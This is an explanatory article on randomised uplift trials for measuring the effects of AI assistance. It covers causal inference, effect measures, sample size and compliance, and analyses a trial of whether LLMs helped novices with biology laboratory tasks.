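# Randomised trials and modelled baselines for measuring the benefits of AI

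## What does it mean to say that AI improved performance?

A randomised uplift trial measures how access to an AI system changes what people can do. Researchers randomly assign people or tasks to work with the AI or without it, then compare the results. The design comes from medicine, where randomised controlled trials are the standard way to learn whether a treatment works, and researchers have since used it to study software development, legal work, customer service and biological threats. Many published claims about the benefits of AI rest instead on a modelled baseline, an estimate of performance without AI that does not come from a randomly assigned comparison group. The estimate might come from a worker's guess, last year's records or another AI model.

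Uplift is the change in people's performance that access to AI causes. The word suggests a gain, but the change can be zero or negative. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 experts who run uplift studies, and they call the term a misnomer because some studies, such as Becker and colleagues' study of software developers, find no improvement. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label, on the ground that it makes improvement the expected result and so biases how researchers design and report their studies. The paper prefers "treatment effect", the statisticians' term for a change in either direction. It also notes that OpenAI has used "uplift" for the change in a model's performance from one version to the next, which does not involve human performance.

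The same method can be used to measure a benefit or a risk. An employer wants to know whether a chatbot makes staff more productive, and a government wants to know whether it brings a novice closer to making a biological weapon. A finding of no effect would disappoint the employer and reassure the government. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, seven were at least partly about worst-case misuse.

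### One person, one task

Suppose an analyst has one afternoon to find an error in a large spreadsheet. Her score is 1 if she finds it and 0 if she doesn't. Y(1) is her score if she works with an AI system, and Y(0) is her score if she works without one. The effect of the AI on her score for this task is Y(1) − Y(0).

Suppose she uses the AI and finds the error, so Y(1) = 1. The AI's effect depends on Y(0), which nobody saw. The effect is zero if she would have found the error anyway and 1 if she would have missed it, and her success does not show which is true. *Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2020), a textbook for health and social scientists, illustrates this with two heart-transplant patients. Zeus dies five days after his transplant and would have lived without it, while Hera survives hers and would have survived without it too. We can conclude that the transplant had an effect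 on Zeus and none on Hera only because the example supposes that we know, perhaps "by divine revelation", what would have happened otherwise.

Statisticians call Y(1) and Y(0) potential outcomes because, before the analyst starts work, either could still happen. Some prefer "counterfactual outcomes", although one of the two has actually happened once she finishes. In discussions of AI, "the counterfactual" usually means the unobserved outcome, which is what would have happened to the same people or tasks without the AI.

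In *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986), the statistician Paul Holland named this difficulty the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. Nobody can observe both outcomes on the same unit, so nobody can observe the effect on that unit. Having the analyst do the task twice doesn't solve the problem, because by the second attempt she knows where the error is. Repetition does work for a light switch, Holland's contrasting example, because most people are willing to assume that flicking the switch once doesn't change what it does next time. That assumption is much harder to defend for people, who learn and get tired.

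### From one person to an average

Since the individual effect is out of reach, researchers settle for an average over a group. The average effect is E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where E stands for the mean across everyone in the group. A mean of differences equals the difference between the means, so

E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)].

This step makes measurement possible because the two averages on the right-hand side can come from different people, whereas the left-hand side requires both outcomes from every person.

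An average effect does not show how the effect varies from person to person. Imagine 100 analysts, of whom 30 would find the error with AI and 20 would find it without. The average effect is 0.10, or 10 percentage points. Perhaps 20 of them would succeed either way and another 10 only with AI. Or perhaps 5 would succeed either way, 25 only with AI, and 15 only without it. The two success rates are the same in both cases, so they cannot be used to distinguish them. Holland warns that where effects vary a lot between people, the average may be irrelevant to a particular person, however carefully it is estimated. Researchers can partly check for such variation by estimating the effect separately in subgroups, such as novices and experts. If the estimates differ, the effect is not the same for everyone.

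### Two ways to supply the missing outcome

For people who used the AI, the missing average is how well they would have done without it. A randomised trial estimates this average with a control arm, a group assigned by chance alone to work without the AI. Because chance assignment is unrelated to skill, motivation or the difficulty of the task, the two arms of a large enough trial resemble each other on average, even in ways the researchers never thought to measure. The control arm's results can therefore stand in for what the AI arm would have achieved without the AI. Holland calls this the statistical solution. Its central assumption is independence, meaning that a person's assigned arm is unrelated to either of that person's potential outcomes.

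Suppose instead that a firm offers the AI to all its analysts and the more capable half choose to use it. Without AI, 28% of these users would have found the error, against 12% of the non-users, or 20% overall. If the AI adds 10 points in either group, the firm observes 38% success among users and 12% among non-users. Of this 26-point gap, 10 points come from the AI and 16 from the existing difference between the groups, which is selection bias. In Holland's formula, when the AI helps everyone equally, the observed gap equals the true effect plus the difference in Y(0) between users and non-users. Random assignment makes that difference zero on average.

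Random assignment does not solve every problem. Y(1) must refer to the outcome with one version of the AI system, which it no longer does if the developer updates the model during the trial and some participants get a different system from others. One person's result must also not depend on which arm someone else is in. Hernán and Robins call a breach of this condition interference, and it arises easily when colleagues in the AI arm pass on what they have learned to colleagues in the control arm. A third problem is contamination, where people in the control arm use AI anyway, as anyone with an internet connection can. One of the experts whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed contrasted this with a drug trial, in which patients outside the treatment group probably can't get the drug.

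A modelled baseline fills the gap by assuming that some other observation equals the missing one. Holland calls this general approach the scientific solution, and notes that laboratory science has progressed far with it and that people rely on it every day. A firm that compares this year's output with last year's assumes that output would have held steady without the AI. A researcher who compares AI users with similar non-users assumes that the two groups are alike in every respect that matters, which was false in the example of the self-selecting analysts. Anyone who asks workers, or a language model, how long a task would have taken by hand assumes that the answers are right on average. More data will not correct a false assumption of this kind. If workers overestimate the manual time by a third on average, surveying a million of them will produce a precise estimate that is still a third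 too high.

Holland points out that both solutions depend on assumptions nobody can fully test. But researchers who run a trial create the independence themselves, by a physical procedure that others can inspect, whereas anyone who uses a modelled baseline has to argue that the world happened to provide a fair comparison. Sometimes it did. If a task took every employee about an hour for ten years, it probably would have taken about an hour this year without AI.

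The word "baseline" can cause confusion. *Principles and Guidelines* observes that some researchers use it for a control group and others for a measurement of the same people before they got the AI. An earlier measurement can't replace a control group, because people can improve between measurements for reasons unrelated to AI. Paskov and colleagues reserve "control condition" for the comparison within a study and "baseline" for reference points that help readers compare studies.

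Researchers need to describe the condition that Y(0) represents, whichever method they use to estimate it. Holland argues that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause, and "without AI" can mean with a search engine, a textbook, a colleague or the autocomplete that programmers had before AI coding assistants. Each gives a different Y(0), and so a different effect for the same AI.

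### Four numbers from one result

In the example of the 100 analysts, researchers might run a large trial in which 30% of the AI arm and 20% of the control arm find the error. They could correctly report this result in several ways.

The risk difference is 30% − 20% = 10 percentage points, where "risk" means the probability of success. The risk ratio is 0.30 / 0.20 = 1.5. The odds ratio compares successes per failure, which are 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.43 with AI and 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25 without, giving a ratio of 1.71. Failures fell from 80% to 70%, so the risk ratio for failure is 0.70 / 0.80 = 0.875. The same trial can therefore be reported as a 50% increase in the success rate or a 12.5% reduction in the failure rate.

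Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024) compare these measures in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, a chapter of Cochrane's handbook for reviewers of medical trials. Swapping successes for failures only flips the sign of the risk difference and inverts the odds ratio, but it can change a risk ratio substantially. As a rule of thumb, they suggest counting whichever outcome is less common.

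The risk ratio also can't be higher than 1 divided by the control arm's success rate, because no success rate can exceed 100%. If the control rate is 20%, the maximum is 1 / 0.20 = 5, even if every analyst using the AI gets the right answer. The table keeps the gain at 10 percentage points and varies only the control rate.

| Success without AI | Success with AI | Risk ratio | Odds ratio | Highest possible risk ratio |
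|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 3.00 | 3.35 | 20 |
| 20% | 30% | 1.50 | 1.71 | 5 |
| 50% | 60% | 1.20 | 1.50 | 2 |
| 80% | 90% | 1.13 | 2.25 | 1.25 |

An AI that adds 10 percentage points triples the success rate in the first row but produces only a small relative gain in the last. This matters when comparing trials, because hard tasks leave room for much larger ratios than easy ones. It also matters when applying a ratio from one setting to another. For example, applying the first row's risk ratio of 3 to a group that already succeeds 40% of the time would predict a success rate of 120%.

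The last row shows why an odds ratio should not be read as a risk ratio. Reading 2.25 as "2.25 times as likely" would imply a success rate of 180%. Higgins and colleagues warn that this misreading is common in published work and always exaggerates the effect, especially when the outcome is frequent.

At the other extreme, a control arm with no successes leaves the risk ratio undefined, because calculating it would mean dividing by zero. The usual fix is to add 0.5 to each cell of the results table. If 5 of 50 people succeed with AI and none of 50 succeed without it, the fix gives a risk ratio of 11. If one person in the control arm had succeeded, the ratio would have been 5, while the risk difference would have fallen only from 10 percentage points to 8. In *The Upper Limits of Risk Ratios and Recommendations for Reporting Risk Ratios*, Chao, Wu and colleagues recommend checking a reported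 ratio against its maximum possible value and repeat the long-standing advice to publish the absolute difference next to it.

*Principles and Guidelines* offers a template for a claim that a reader can check, though most headlines leave out more than half of its elements. For the invented trial, the claim would read roughly as follows: among junior analysts looking for a spreadsheet error over one afternoon, those assigned to the AI had a success rate an estimated 10 points higher than those who had only a search engine (30% compared with 20%, with a stated margin of error), and any wider claim needs more evidence.

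### When the outcome is time

Many workplace studies measure how long a task takes. If AI cuts the average time from 60 minutes to 40, workers spend 33% less time on each task and complete 50% more tasks per hour. Both figures are correct, but the gap between them widens as the effect grows. Spending 50% less time means 100% more output per hour, and spending 90% less time means 900% more. When AI slows work down, the change in time is the larger percentage. If the average rises from 60 minutes to 72, workers spend 20% more time on each task and complete 17% fewer tasks per hour.

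The conversion assumes that the analysts fill the freed minutes with more of the same work, done equally well. If they spend that time waiting for the next assignment, they still save time but produce no extra output.

Averages can also mislead. Suppose one task takes 100 minutes by hand and another takes 20. With AI, the long task takes 50 minutes and the short one 30. The average time falls by a third, from 60 minutes to 40. But the long task takes 50% less time and the short one 50% more, so the average percentage change is zero.

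## How does a randomised uplift trial work?

A success rate is hard to interpret unless researchers say who was tested, on what task and with which AI system. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, help beginners with laboratory work that resembles building a virus from its genetic sequence. They recruited 153 people around Boston, none with more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques, and had them work alone over 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. The AI arm could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the control arm could use only the internet. The main outcome was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA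 and producing a harmless virus.

These choices limit what anyone can conclude from the trial. The participants were beginners who had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory themselves, so the trial didn't test whether AI would help with either.

### People, tasks or workplaces

Hong and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one arm for the whole trial. This suits a study of learning, because people who switched out of the chatbot arm would still know what the chatbot had taught them.

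*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) randomised tasks rather than people. Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, on software projects they already worked on. For nearly all of these tasks, a simulated coin flip decided whether the programmer could use AI. Each programmer therefore worked both with and without AI, so differences in skill between programmers had little effect on the comparison. If the programmers had instead been split into two groups of eight, one unusually fast programmer could have skewed the result.

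The programmers defined each job before it was randomly assigned. Had they done so afterwards, those with AI might have split one job into two or chosen easier ones, and the two sets of jobs would no longer have been comparable. Randomising jobs can let one condition affect the other, though. A programmer who learns a trick from the AI can use it on a later job without AI, and Becker's participants sometimes worked on several jobs at once.

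Where colleagues sit together and share tips, researchers may need to randomise whole offices rather than individuals. This prevents most of the sharing between arms but requires more people. Colleagues tend to resemble each other, so 20 people from one office provide less information than 20 people from 20 offices. The standard correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people per office and ρ is the share of the variation in results that lies between offices. With 20 people per office and ρ = 0.05, the trial needs 1.95 times as many people.

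### Why chance balances the arms

Suppose four people enter a trial, of whom two would succeed without AI and two would fail. There are six ways to choose two people for the AI arm. One puts both able people there, one puts both in the control arm, and four put one in each. If all six are equally likely, the difference in ability between the arms, averaged over the six, is zero. The same is true of every other trait, measured or not, because the draw doesn't depend on any of them.

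Random assignment balances the arms on average over all possible draws, but each trial uses only one draw, and two of the six draws above are completely lopsided. Such draws are rare in larger trials. If 40% of participants have some useful trait, the shares with that trait in the two arms will typically differ by about 15 percentage points in a trial of 40 people and about 3 points in a trial of 1,000. The margin of error around a trial's result accounts for this imbalance, even in traits nobody measured, because statisticians calculate the margin from the same chance process.

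Researchers can balance the arms better on traits they can measure by using stratified randomisation, which means sorting people into groups and randomising separately within each. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends stratifying on AI literacy and subject expertise. For trials with fewer than 500 people, it also recommends randomising in blocks, such as blocks of four with two people assigned to each arm, to keep the arms similar in size. Hong and colleagues stratified only on whether people preferred the morning or the afternoon session, because the arms worked in separate spaces and each session needed enough workstations. They left the balance of prior experience to chance, and the arms came out similar.

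The draw also has to be protected from anyone who might want to influence it. A recruiter who knows that the next place is in the AI arm could save it for a promising candidate. In Hong's trial, an independent statistician made the draw using random numbers that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes. The team had registered in advance which numbers it would use, so nobody could quietly repeat the draw until they got a result they liked.

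In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned participants with engineering backgrounds, but ten participants without science backgrounds alternated between working with and without AI. Alternation gives everyone time in both conditions, but it is predictable. Someone who knows that the next task comes without AI can choose an easier task or try less hard. Zhang's team reduced the risk of participants choosing easier tasks by steering them towards whichever set of questions had the fewest completed answers.

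### Training, access and marking

Hong and colleagues gave all 153 participants a four-hour introduction to using LLMs before randomly assigning them to the two arms. Both arms therefore had the same preparation, and anyone who dropped out during the training would have done so without knowing their arm. Becker and colleagues trained their programmers on Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI that only 44% of them had used before, and checked that each could use it on their own code.

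Keeping AI away from the control arm takes more work. Hong's participants used laptops supplied by the study, and firewalls blocked AI tools for the control arm, including the AI summaries in search results. Control participants could read online forums but not post on them, because other users might have given them the same help as an AI. The rules also forbade studying at home. In exit surveys, 4 of the 76 people in the control arm said they had occasionally used AI anyway.

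Becker's programmers worked much as they normally would, so the researchers relied on screen recordings and labelled 143 hours of them in detail. Zhang and colleagues logged every request to the models on their own platform but could not rule out that participants used AI elsewhere. They argue that most of the people doing written tasks had little reason to cheat, because they were paid by the hour with no bonus for good answers.

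Participants know whether they have a chatbot, but a trial can hide this from the people who judge their work. In Hong's trial, each participant submitted samples under a secret code. Two couriers with no part in the design or analysis collected the samples and mixed the two arms together before assessment. The assessors therefore could not favour either arm, even unconsciously.

A trial with five tasks and several ways of counting success gives researchers many results to choose from. Pre-registration limits that choice by putting the main outcome and the planned test on public record in advance. Hong and colleagues registered theirs before participants started, and added a full analysis plan before they learned who was in which arm. After the trial ended, they cut the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original figure, because they had given participants too little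 DNA to reach that figure. They also replaced the planned statistical test with one suited to small numbers of successes. The team made both changes while still blind to the arms, so nobody could have known which arm would gain.

### How many people a trial needs

A trial can miss a real effect by bad luck. Statistical power is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists, and researchers usually aim for 80% or 90%. To compare two success rates, they need roughly

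n per arm = (z_α + z_β)² × [p0(1 − p0) + p1(1 − p1)] / (p1 − p0)²

where p0 is the expected success rate in the control arm and p1 the expected rate in the AI arm. The value of z_α depends on how strict the test is. For a one-sided 5% test, which would wrongly report a gain 5% of the time if AI had no effect, it is 1.645. The value of z_β depends on the power and is 1.282 for 90%. The terms in square brackets measure how much yes-or-no results vary from person to person.

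Suppose 5% of people succeed without AI and the researchers want to detect a rise to 10%. Then (1.645 + 1.282)² = 8.567, the bracket is 0.0475 + 0.09 = 0.1375, and the squared difference is 0.05² = 0.0025. The trial therefore needs 8.567 × 0.1375 / 0.0025 ≈ 471 people per arm, or about 940 altogether.

The difference between the rates affects the sample size most because the formula squares it. Detecting a rise from 20% to 30% takes 317 people per arm, while a rise from 20% to 25% takes about 1,190. Trials of rare successes also need many people. A rise from 1% to 2% doubles the rate but takes about 2,500 people per arm to detect. Accepting lower power reduces the number somewhat. *The impact of a multifaceted intervention to reduce potentially inappropriate prescribing*, a study of older hospital patients, used the same formula for a change from 30% to 20% and needed 229 patients per group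 at 80% power.

Few uplift trials are this large. The median sample among the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners was 110 people, or 55 per arm if split evenly. If 20% of the control arm succeed, a trial of that size has 90% power only if AI raises the success rate to about 45% or more. Trials that score people on a scale, or give each person many tasks, can manage with fewer people. The calculation also depends on guessing p0 correctly. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, so they needed about 75 people per arm, but far fewer participants succeeded than expected and the trial had much less power than planned.

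A one-sided test needs fewer people because it tests only for a gain. It can't establish a loss, which is a drawback when AI might make performance worse. In the example of 5% against 10%, a two-sided test at the 5% significance level would need about 580 people per arm. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends a 0.5% level for new claims about AI, because early false positives would set bad precedents. That stricter level would raise the number to about 920 per arm. The paper also warns that testing whether the effect differs between groups, such as novices and experts, takes roughly four times the sample needed for the main effect.

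### Who counts in the analysis

By the end of a trial, some people have left and others have ignored their instructions. An intention-to-treat analysis compares everyone according to the group they were randomly assigned to, whatever they did afterwards. Hong and colleagues kept all 153 people in their main analysis, including 25 who left early or missed too many sessions. A per-protocol analysis includes only the people who followed the plan, which in this trial were the 128 who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions.

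For the cell-growing task, the difference between the arms met the usual 0.05 threshold only when the analysis was limited to participants who followed the plan. Among those participants, 79.7% of the AI arm and 62.5% of the control arm succeeded, a gap of 17.2 percentage points (p = 0.025). Among everyone assigned, the rates were 68.8% and 55.3%, a gap of 13.5 points (p = 0.059).

The per-protocol result is still weaker evidence, because randomisation balanced the original 153 people, not the 128 who stayed. If AI kept struggling participants coming back while similar people in the control arm gave up, the remaining control group would be unusually able and the comparison would understate the benefit. If frustration with the AI drove out the weakest people in the AI arm, the comparison would overstate the benefit. The analysis excluded 13 people from the AI arm and 12 from the control arm.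 These similar numbers are no sign of a problem, but the kinds of people excluded could still have differed between the arms.

### From being offered AI to using it

Intention-to-treat measures the effect of offering AI, which is often what an employer deciding whether to buy it wants to know. Someone else may want the effect of using it. Suppose 80% of the AI arm use the AI, 20% of the control arm find a way to use it too, and the AI arm's success rate is 10 percentage points higher. Comparing users with non-users would bring back selection bias. Instead, researchers divide the difference in success by the difference in use:

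10 / (0.80 − 0.20) = 16.7 percentage points.

People in the trial fall into three groups, according to what they would do in each arm. About 20% would use AI in either arm, since that share used it in the control arm. Another 20% would never use it, since that share declined it in the AI arm. The other 60% use it only if the researchers offer it. Randomisation puts the same mix in both arms on average, and the first two groups behave the same way in each, so the whole 10-point gap must come from the 60%. Their gain averages 10 points when spread across everyone, so their own average gain is 10 / 0.60 = 16.7 points. Statisticians call this the complier average causal effect.

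The argument depends on more than random assignment. No participant may do the opposite of what their assignment encourages, for example by using AI only because the researchers forbade it. The offer of AI must affect results only by changing whether people use it. If being in the AI arm made everyone try harder and that added 2 points, AI use would account for only 8 of the 10 points, and the corrected figure would be 13.3. "Use" must also mean the same thing in both arms, which is doubtful if people in the AI arm have a leading model all day and people in the control arm secretly ask a free one a few questions. Finally, one participant's assignment must not affect another's AI use or results.

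Even when all this holds, the 16.7 points apply only to the people whose use depended on the offer. An employer can't use the figure to predict what would happen if it compelled the reluctant 20% to use AI. The correction also doesn't make a doubtful result more certain, because it increases the margin of error along with the estimate. A result of 10 points, plus or minus 12, becomes about 17 points, plus or minus 20. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends reporting intention-to-treat as the main result and the corrected figure as a check.

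Contamination, where people in the control arm use AI, makes a gain harder to detect. If 60% of the control arm used AI instead of 20%, the gap in use between the arms would shrink from 60 points to 20, and a true gain of 16.7 points among those affected would appear as a difference of 3.3 points instead of 10. Detecting a difference a third as large takes about nine times as many people.

### What practitioners say goes wrong

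Paskov and colleagues interviewed their 16 practitioners in July and August 2025 and revised the resulting paper in May 2026. They list nine threats to uplift trials, with remedies the practitioners proposed. The sample is limited, since only 16 of the 53 people approached took part, 14 of them worked at US institutions, and only one worked at an AI company. The paper describes the remedies as early attempts, so its evidence for the threats is stronger than its evidence for the remedies.

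A model can change during a trial, which Paskov and colleagues consider the threat most specific to AI. One interviewee, who was designing a cybersecurity study, found that a model had begun refusing requests it used to accept, and the earlier version was no longer available. The proposed remedy depends on developers agreeing to guarantee researchers a fixed, labelled version for the whole study. Hong and colleagues instead gave the AI arm new models as they came out, the last of them four days before the trial ended. Zhang and colleagues also added a model, Claude Opus 4, halfway through, though only 11% of participants used it. If everyone in the AI arm gets the new model at once, the comparison with the control arm remains fair, but the result applies to a changing mixture of systems. Fixing the version makes the result easier to interpret, but the model may be out of date by publication.

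Practitioners suggested more remedies for contamination and spillover than for any other problem, including restricted laptops, blocked websites, separate rooms or schedules, and monitoring of the control arm. They also suggested an amnesty after the trial, in which people can admit to using AI without penalty. Some would remove rule-breakers from the data, but this has the same weakness as a per-protocol analysis, since people who cheat may be unusually determined or unusually stuck. Hong and colleagues included the four people who admitted using AI in their main analysis, and found that leaving them out changed none of the conclusions. Incentives are harder to settle, because paying for good results makes people try as hard as they would in real life but also gives the control arm a reason to cheat.

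Tips that pass between the arms shrink the measured benefit, but other kinds of interference can inflate it. If salespeople in the two arms compete for the same customers, each sale that an AI user takes from a colleague in the control arm adds one to the AI arm's total and removes one from the control arm's. The measured difference between the arms grows by two sales, although the firm's total sales haven't changed.

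People also differ in how well they can get a model to show what it can do, which testers call elicitation. One interviewee expected little uplift for a person who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning about it. Researchers can select or stratify participants by skill, train everyone, or adjust for skill in the analysis. Each choice changes what the trial measures. A trial that gives everyone four hours of training measures what AI does for people with that much training, which may be more than most new users get and much less than a determined user would get.

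Participants always know which arm they are in, because there is no placebo for a chatbot. Those with AI may work harder because they expect it to help, and those without it may become discouraged. Blinding the assessors doesn't prevent either effect. *Principles and Guidelines* suggests giving the control arm the same interface with the AI features switched off, and recording how much effort people put in. Participants in both arms of Hong's trial reported similar effort and frustration throughout, which offers some reassurance, although these measures were self-reported. Paskov and colleagues point out that researchers may not want to remove expectations, because people who use AI at work have them too.

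The tasks in a trial can be too artificial for the results to matter. The interviewee working on cybersecurity said of the test environment that "if it's not realistic, then who cares about the uplift that's given?" In studies of misuse, researchers can also test only a few of the routes an attacker might take, and finding no uplift on one route is weak evidence about the others. Practitioners proposed sharing libraries of tasks, asking subject experts before the trial how well each task represents the real one, and scoring the steps within a task separately. Becker and colleagues avoided much of the artificiality by using jobs that the programmers needed to do anyway, but biosecurity researchers don't have that option.

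Researchers also cannot recruit the attackers they are worried about, so they use students or professionals, whose motives and resources are different. Cost causes a milder version of the same problem. One interviewee, for example, studied law students because practising lawyers were too expensive. For workplaces, Paskov and colleagues suggest using the staggered launches that companies often carry out anyway, in which some staff get a new tool before others for reasons unrelated to their ability. The participants are then the workers the company cares about. Researchers can also reweight a sample to resemble the target population, but only on traits they have measured, and reweighting cannot make up for a group that is missing from the sample entirely.

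The remaining threats are the choice of control condition, sparse reporting and the interpretation of old results. Companies often publish so little that, as one interviewee complained, readers can't tell whether participants had a day or a week. For sensitive studies, practitioners suggested giving vetted readers more detail than the public. Changes over time are harder to deal with, because a trial measures how well people use a particular model at the time of the trial, whereas a government deciding whether the model is safe to release needs to know how well people will use it after several years of practice.

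## Did AI help novices in a real biology laboratory?

In the trial by Hong and colleagues, five of the 76 beginners with access to the internet alone completed all three core tasks (6.6%), compared with four of the 77 who also had access to the leading AI models of mid-2025 (5.2%). Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial. Hong's team describes it as the largest and longest randomised trial of whether LLMs help novices with complex biological work in a physical laboratory.

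This comparison was the registered main outcome, and it shows no sign of a benefit. The risk ratio is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, which is roughly the range of true ratios that fit the data. The P value of 0.759 means that if AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the AI arm about 76% of the time. It is not the probability that AI has no effect, because the calculation assumes that it has none.

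The comparison is based on only nine successes, and two more in the AI arm would have moved the risk ratio from 0.79 to 1.18. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, acknowledges that one or two lucky participants could have swung the result.

The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate filters that developers use to block dangerous biological questions. Those filters therefore can't explain why the AI arm did no better.

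### The five tasks taken separately

Participants attempted five tasks, of which three made up the core sequence.

| Task | Success with AI | Success without AI | Risk ratio (95% interval) | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) | 0.329 |
| Cell culture (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | 0.752 |
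| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 0.192 |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 0.290 |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 0.759 |

The AI arm did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. Cell culture came closest, and its difference was significant in the per-protocol analysis (P = 0.025).

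The analysis plan listed every task except micropipetting as a secondary outcome and did not correct for testing four of them. If AI had no effect and the four tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. A common correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.0125, and the p-value for cell culture is above that even in the more favourable version of the result. Hong and colleagues argue that a correction would be too strict because each task reflects a different skill. That is reasonable for a reader who was only ever interested in cell culture, but less so for one who picks the best result from the table.

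Other evidence also suggests that AI helped with cell culture. Participants in the AI arm took an average of 33 days to succeed, compared with 39 in the control arm, counting anyone who had not succeeded by the end as 53 days (P = 0.02). The AI arm also needed fewer attempts, with a median of three compared with four. The team planned the comparison of times before it knew who was in which arm, but only as an exploratory analysis. The team found no significant difference in time for the core sequence.

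The result for virus production is harder to interpret because only people who had passed cell culture could attempt it. Part of the AI arm's lead may reflect the larger number who passed cell culture. Of the 53 people in the AI arm who passed, 14 produced virus (26%), compared with 9 of 42 in the control arm (21%). These rates are also hard to compare, because the people who passed with AI may differ from those who passed without it. Participants also chose which tasks to work on, and some tasks opened later than others. Random assignment still makes it fair to compare the whole arms, but it can't isolate how much AI helped with any one task.

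### Getting further without finishing

A pass-or-fail score doesn't distinguish someone who failed at the last step from someone who never started. To measure partial progress, Hong and colleagues preregistered an intermediate milestone for each task. More of the AI arm reached it in cell culture (75% against 65%), molecular cloning (29% against 24%) and RNA quantification (18% against 9%). In virus production, 13% of each arm reached it. None of the differences was statistically significant either.

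The team then divided the four main tasks into 22 steps and found that the AI arm was ahead at all but one, the final completion of molecular cloning. This exploratory analysis is weaker evidence than it looks because the steps are not independent. Anyone who reached the fifth step of a task had already passed the first four, so an early lead can carry through to the end.

Hong and colleagues dealt with this by counting only the furthest step each person reached. They analysed those results with a Bayesian model, which starts from a rough assumption about how large the effect might be and updates it with the data. Unlike a P value, such a model can give the probability that AI helped, which ranged from 81% to 96% depending on the task. AI therefore probably helped, but an 81% probability leaves nearly one chance in five that it made no difference or slowed people down.

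Hong and colleagues suggest that people who reach late steps may be more likely to finish eventually, and a determined person outside a trial would not have to stop after eight weeks. The trial can't show how many of the participants who reached late steps would have finished with more time, so we don't know whether getting further matters.

### The estimate of 1.4 came afterwards

The trial's most favourable headline figure is that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely. It comes from an unplanned analysis that Hong and colleagues added because so few people had completed the harder tasks. They combined all five tasks in another Bayesian model to get more information from the same participants.

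The model assumes that AI has somewhat similar effects on the five tasks, so the estimate for each task draws partly on results from the other four. It also allows for differences in skill, since the same people tended to succeed at more than one task. Five people in the control arm succeeded at both cloning and virus production, whereas only one or two would have done so if success at one had been unrelated to success at the other.

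For the core sequence, the model estimates a risk ratio of 1.32, with a 95% credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35. If the model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies in that interval. The estimate is above 1, although the observed ratio was 0.79, because the model uses the results from all the individual tasks and the AI arm did better on most of them.

The model predicts a ratio of 1.42 for a "typical" new task of the same kind, performed by new participants. The credible interval is 0.74 to 2.62, and the estimated probability that the ratio is above 1 is 85.5%. (The upper limit matches that of the main result by coincidence.) If 10% of novices could do a new task without AI, the model would predict that about 14% could do it with AI, with a plausible range of 7% to 26%. The prediction is also based on only five tasks, which is a small sample for generalising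 to new ones.

An analysis chosen after a disappointing main result deserves less trust than the same analysis registered in advance. Hong and colleagues reduce this worry by reporting three alternative models, which gave similar pooled estimates. They also chose among the four models by how well each predicted data left out of the fitting. The pooled estimate is a reasonable guess at the size of the effect, but it doesn't overturn the registered result.

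### Why the trial had too little power

Before the trial, the team used pilot work to guess how many people in the control arm would succeed at each core task. It expected 53% for cell culture, 58.5% for molecular cloning and 42% for virus production. Multiplying these gives 13% for all three tasks. The sample-size calculation used 18.8% because the team expected people who did well at cell culture to tend to do well at virus production too. It assumed a rate of 40.4% with AI, which is 21.6 percentage points higher.

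In the control arm, 55% succeeded at cell culture, close to the team's guess. But only 18% succeeded at cloning and 12% at virus production, each less than a third of what the team expected.

Hong and colleagues calculate that, with a control rate of 6.6%, the trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2. An effect of that size would nearly double the success rate, to about 12%, and a trial like this would fail to detect it almost two times out of three. The power to detect an odds ratio of 3, which would raise the rate to about 17%, was 73%. By the formula in the previous section, detecting the rise to 12% with 90% power would take about 440 people per arm, nearly six times as many as took part.

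### What the result rules out

The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the arms runs from 9.9 percentage points in favour of the control arm to 6.9 points in favour of AI. The team had planned for a 21.6-point gain, which is far outside this interval. The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not enable a large share of novices to complete the core sequence in eight weeks.

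The result is consistent with a modest benefit, no benefit or a modest loss. A laboratory manager might not care whether AI helps another 6 people in every 100, but a government worried about biological weapons might care a great deal, because a rise from 6.6% to 13% would double the proportion of novices with the relevant skills.

The result is also specific to the people and models in the trial. One of the trial's authors, in an account published by METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, explains why the real effect might be larger. Many participants may have been slow to learn how to use the models well. For example, 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image, although photographs might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. Other developers may also need months to build useful tools on top of a new model. The author adds that nobody yet knows whether trials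 like this one overstate or understate real-world effects.

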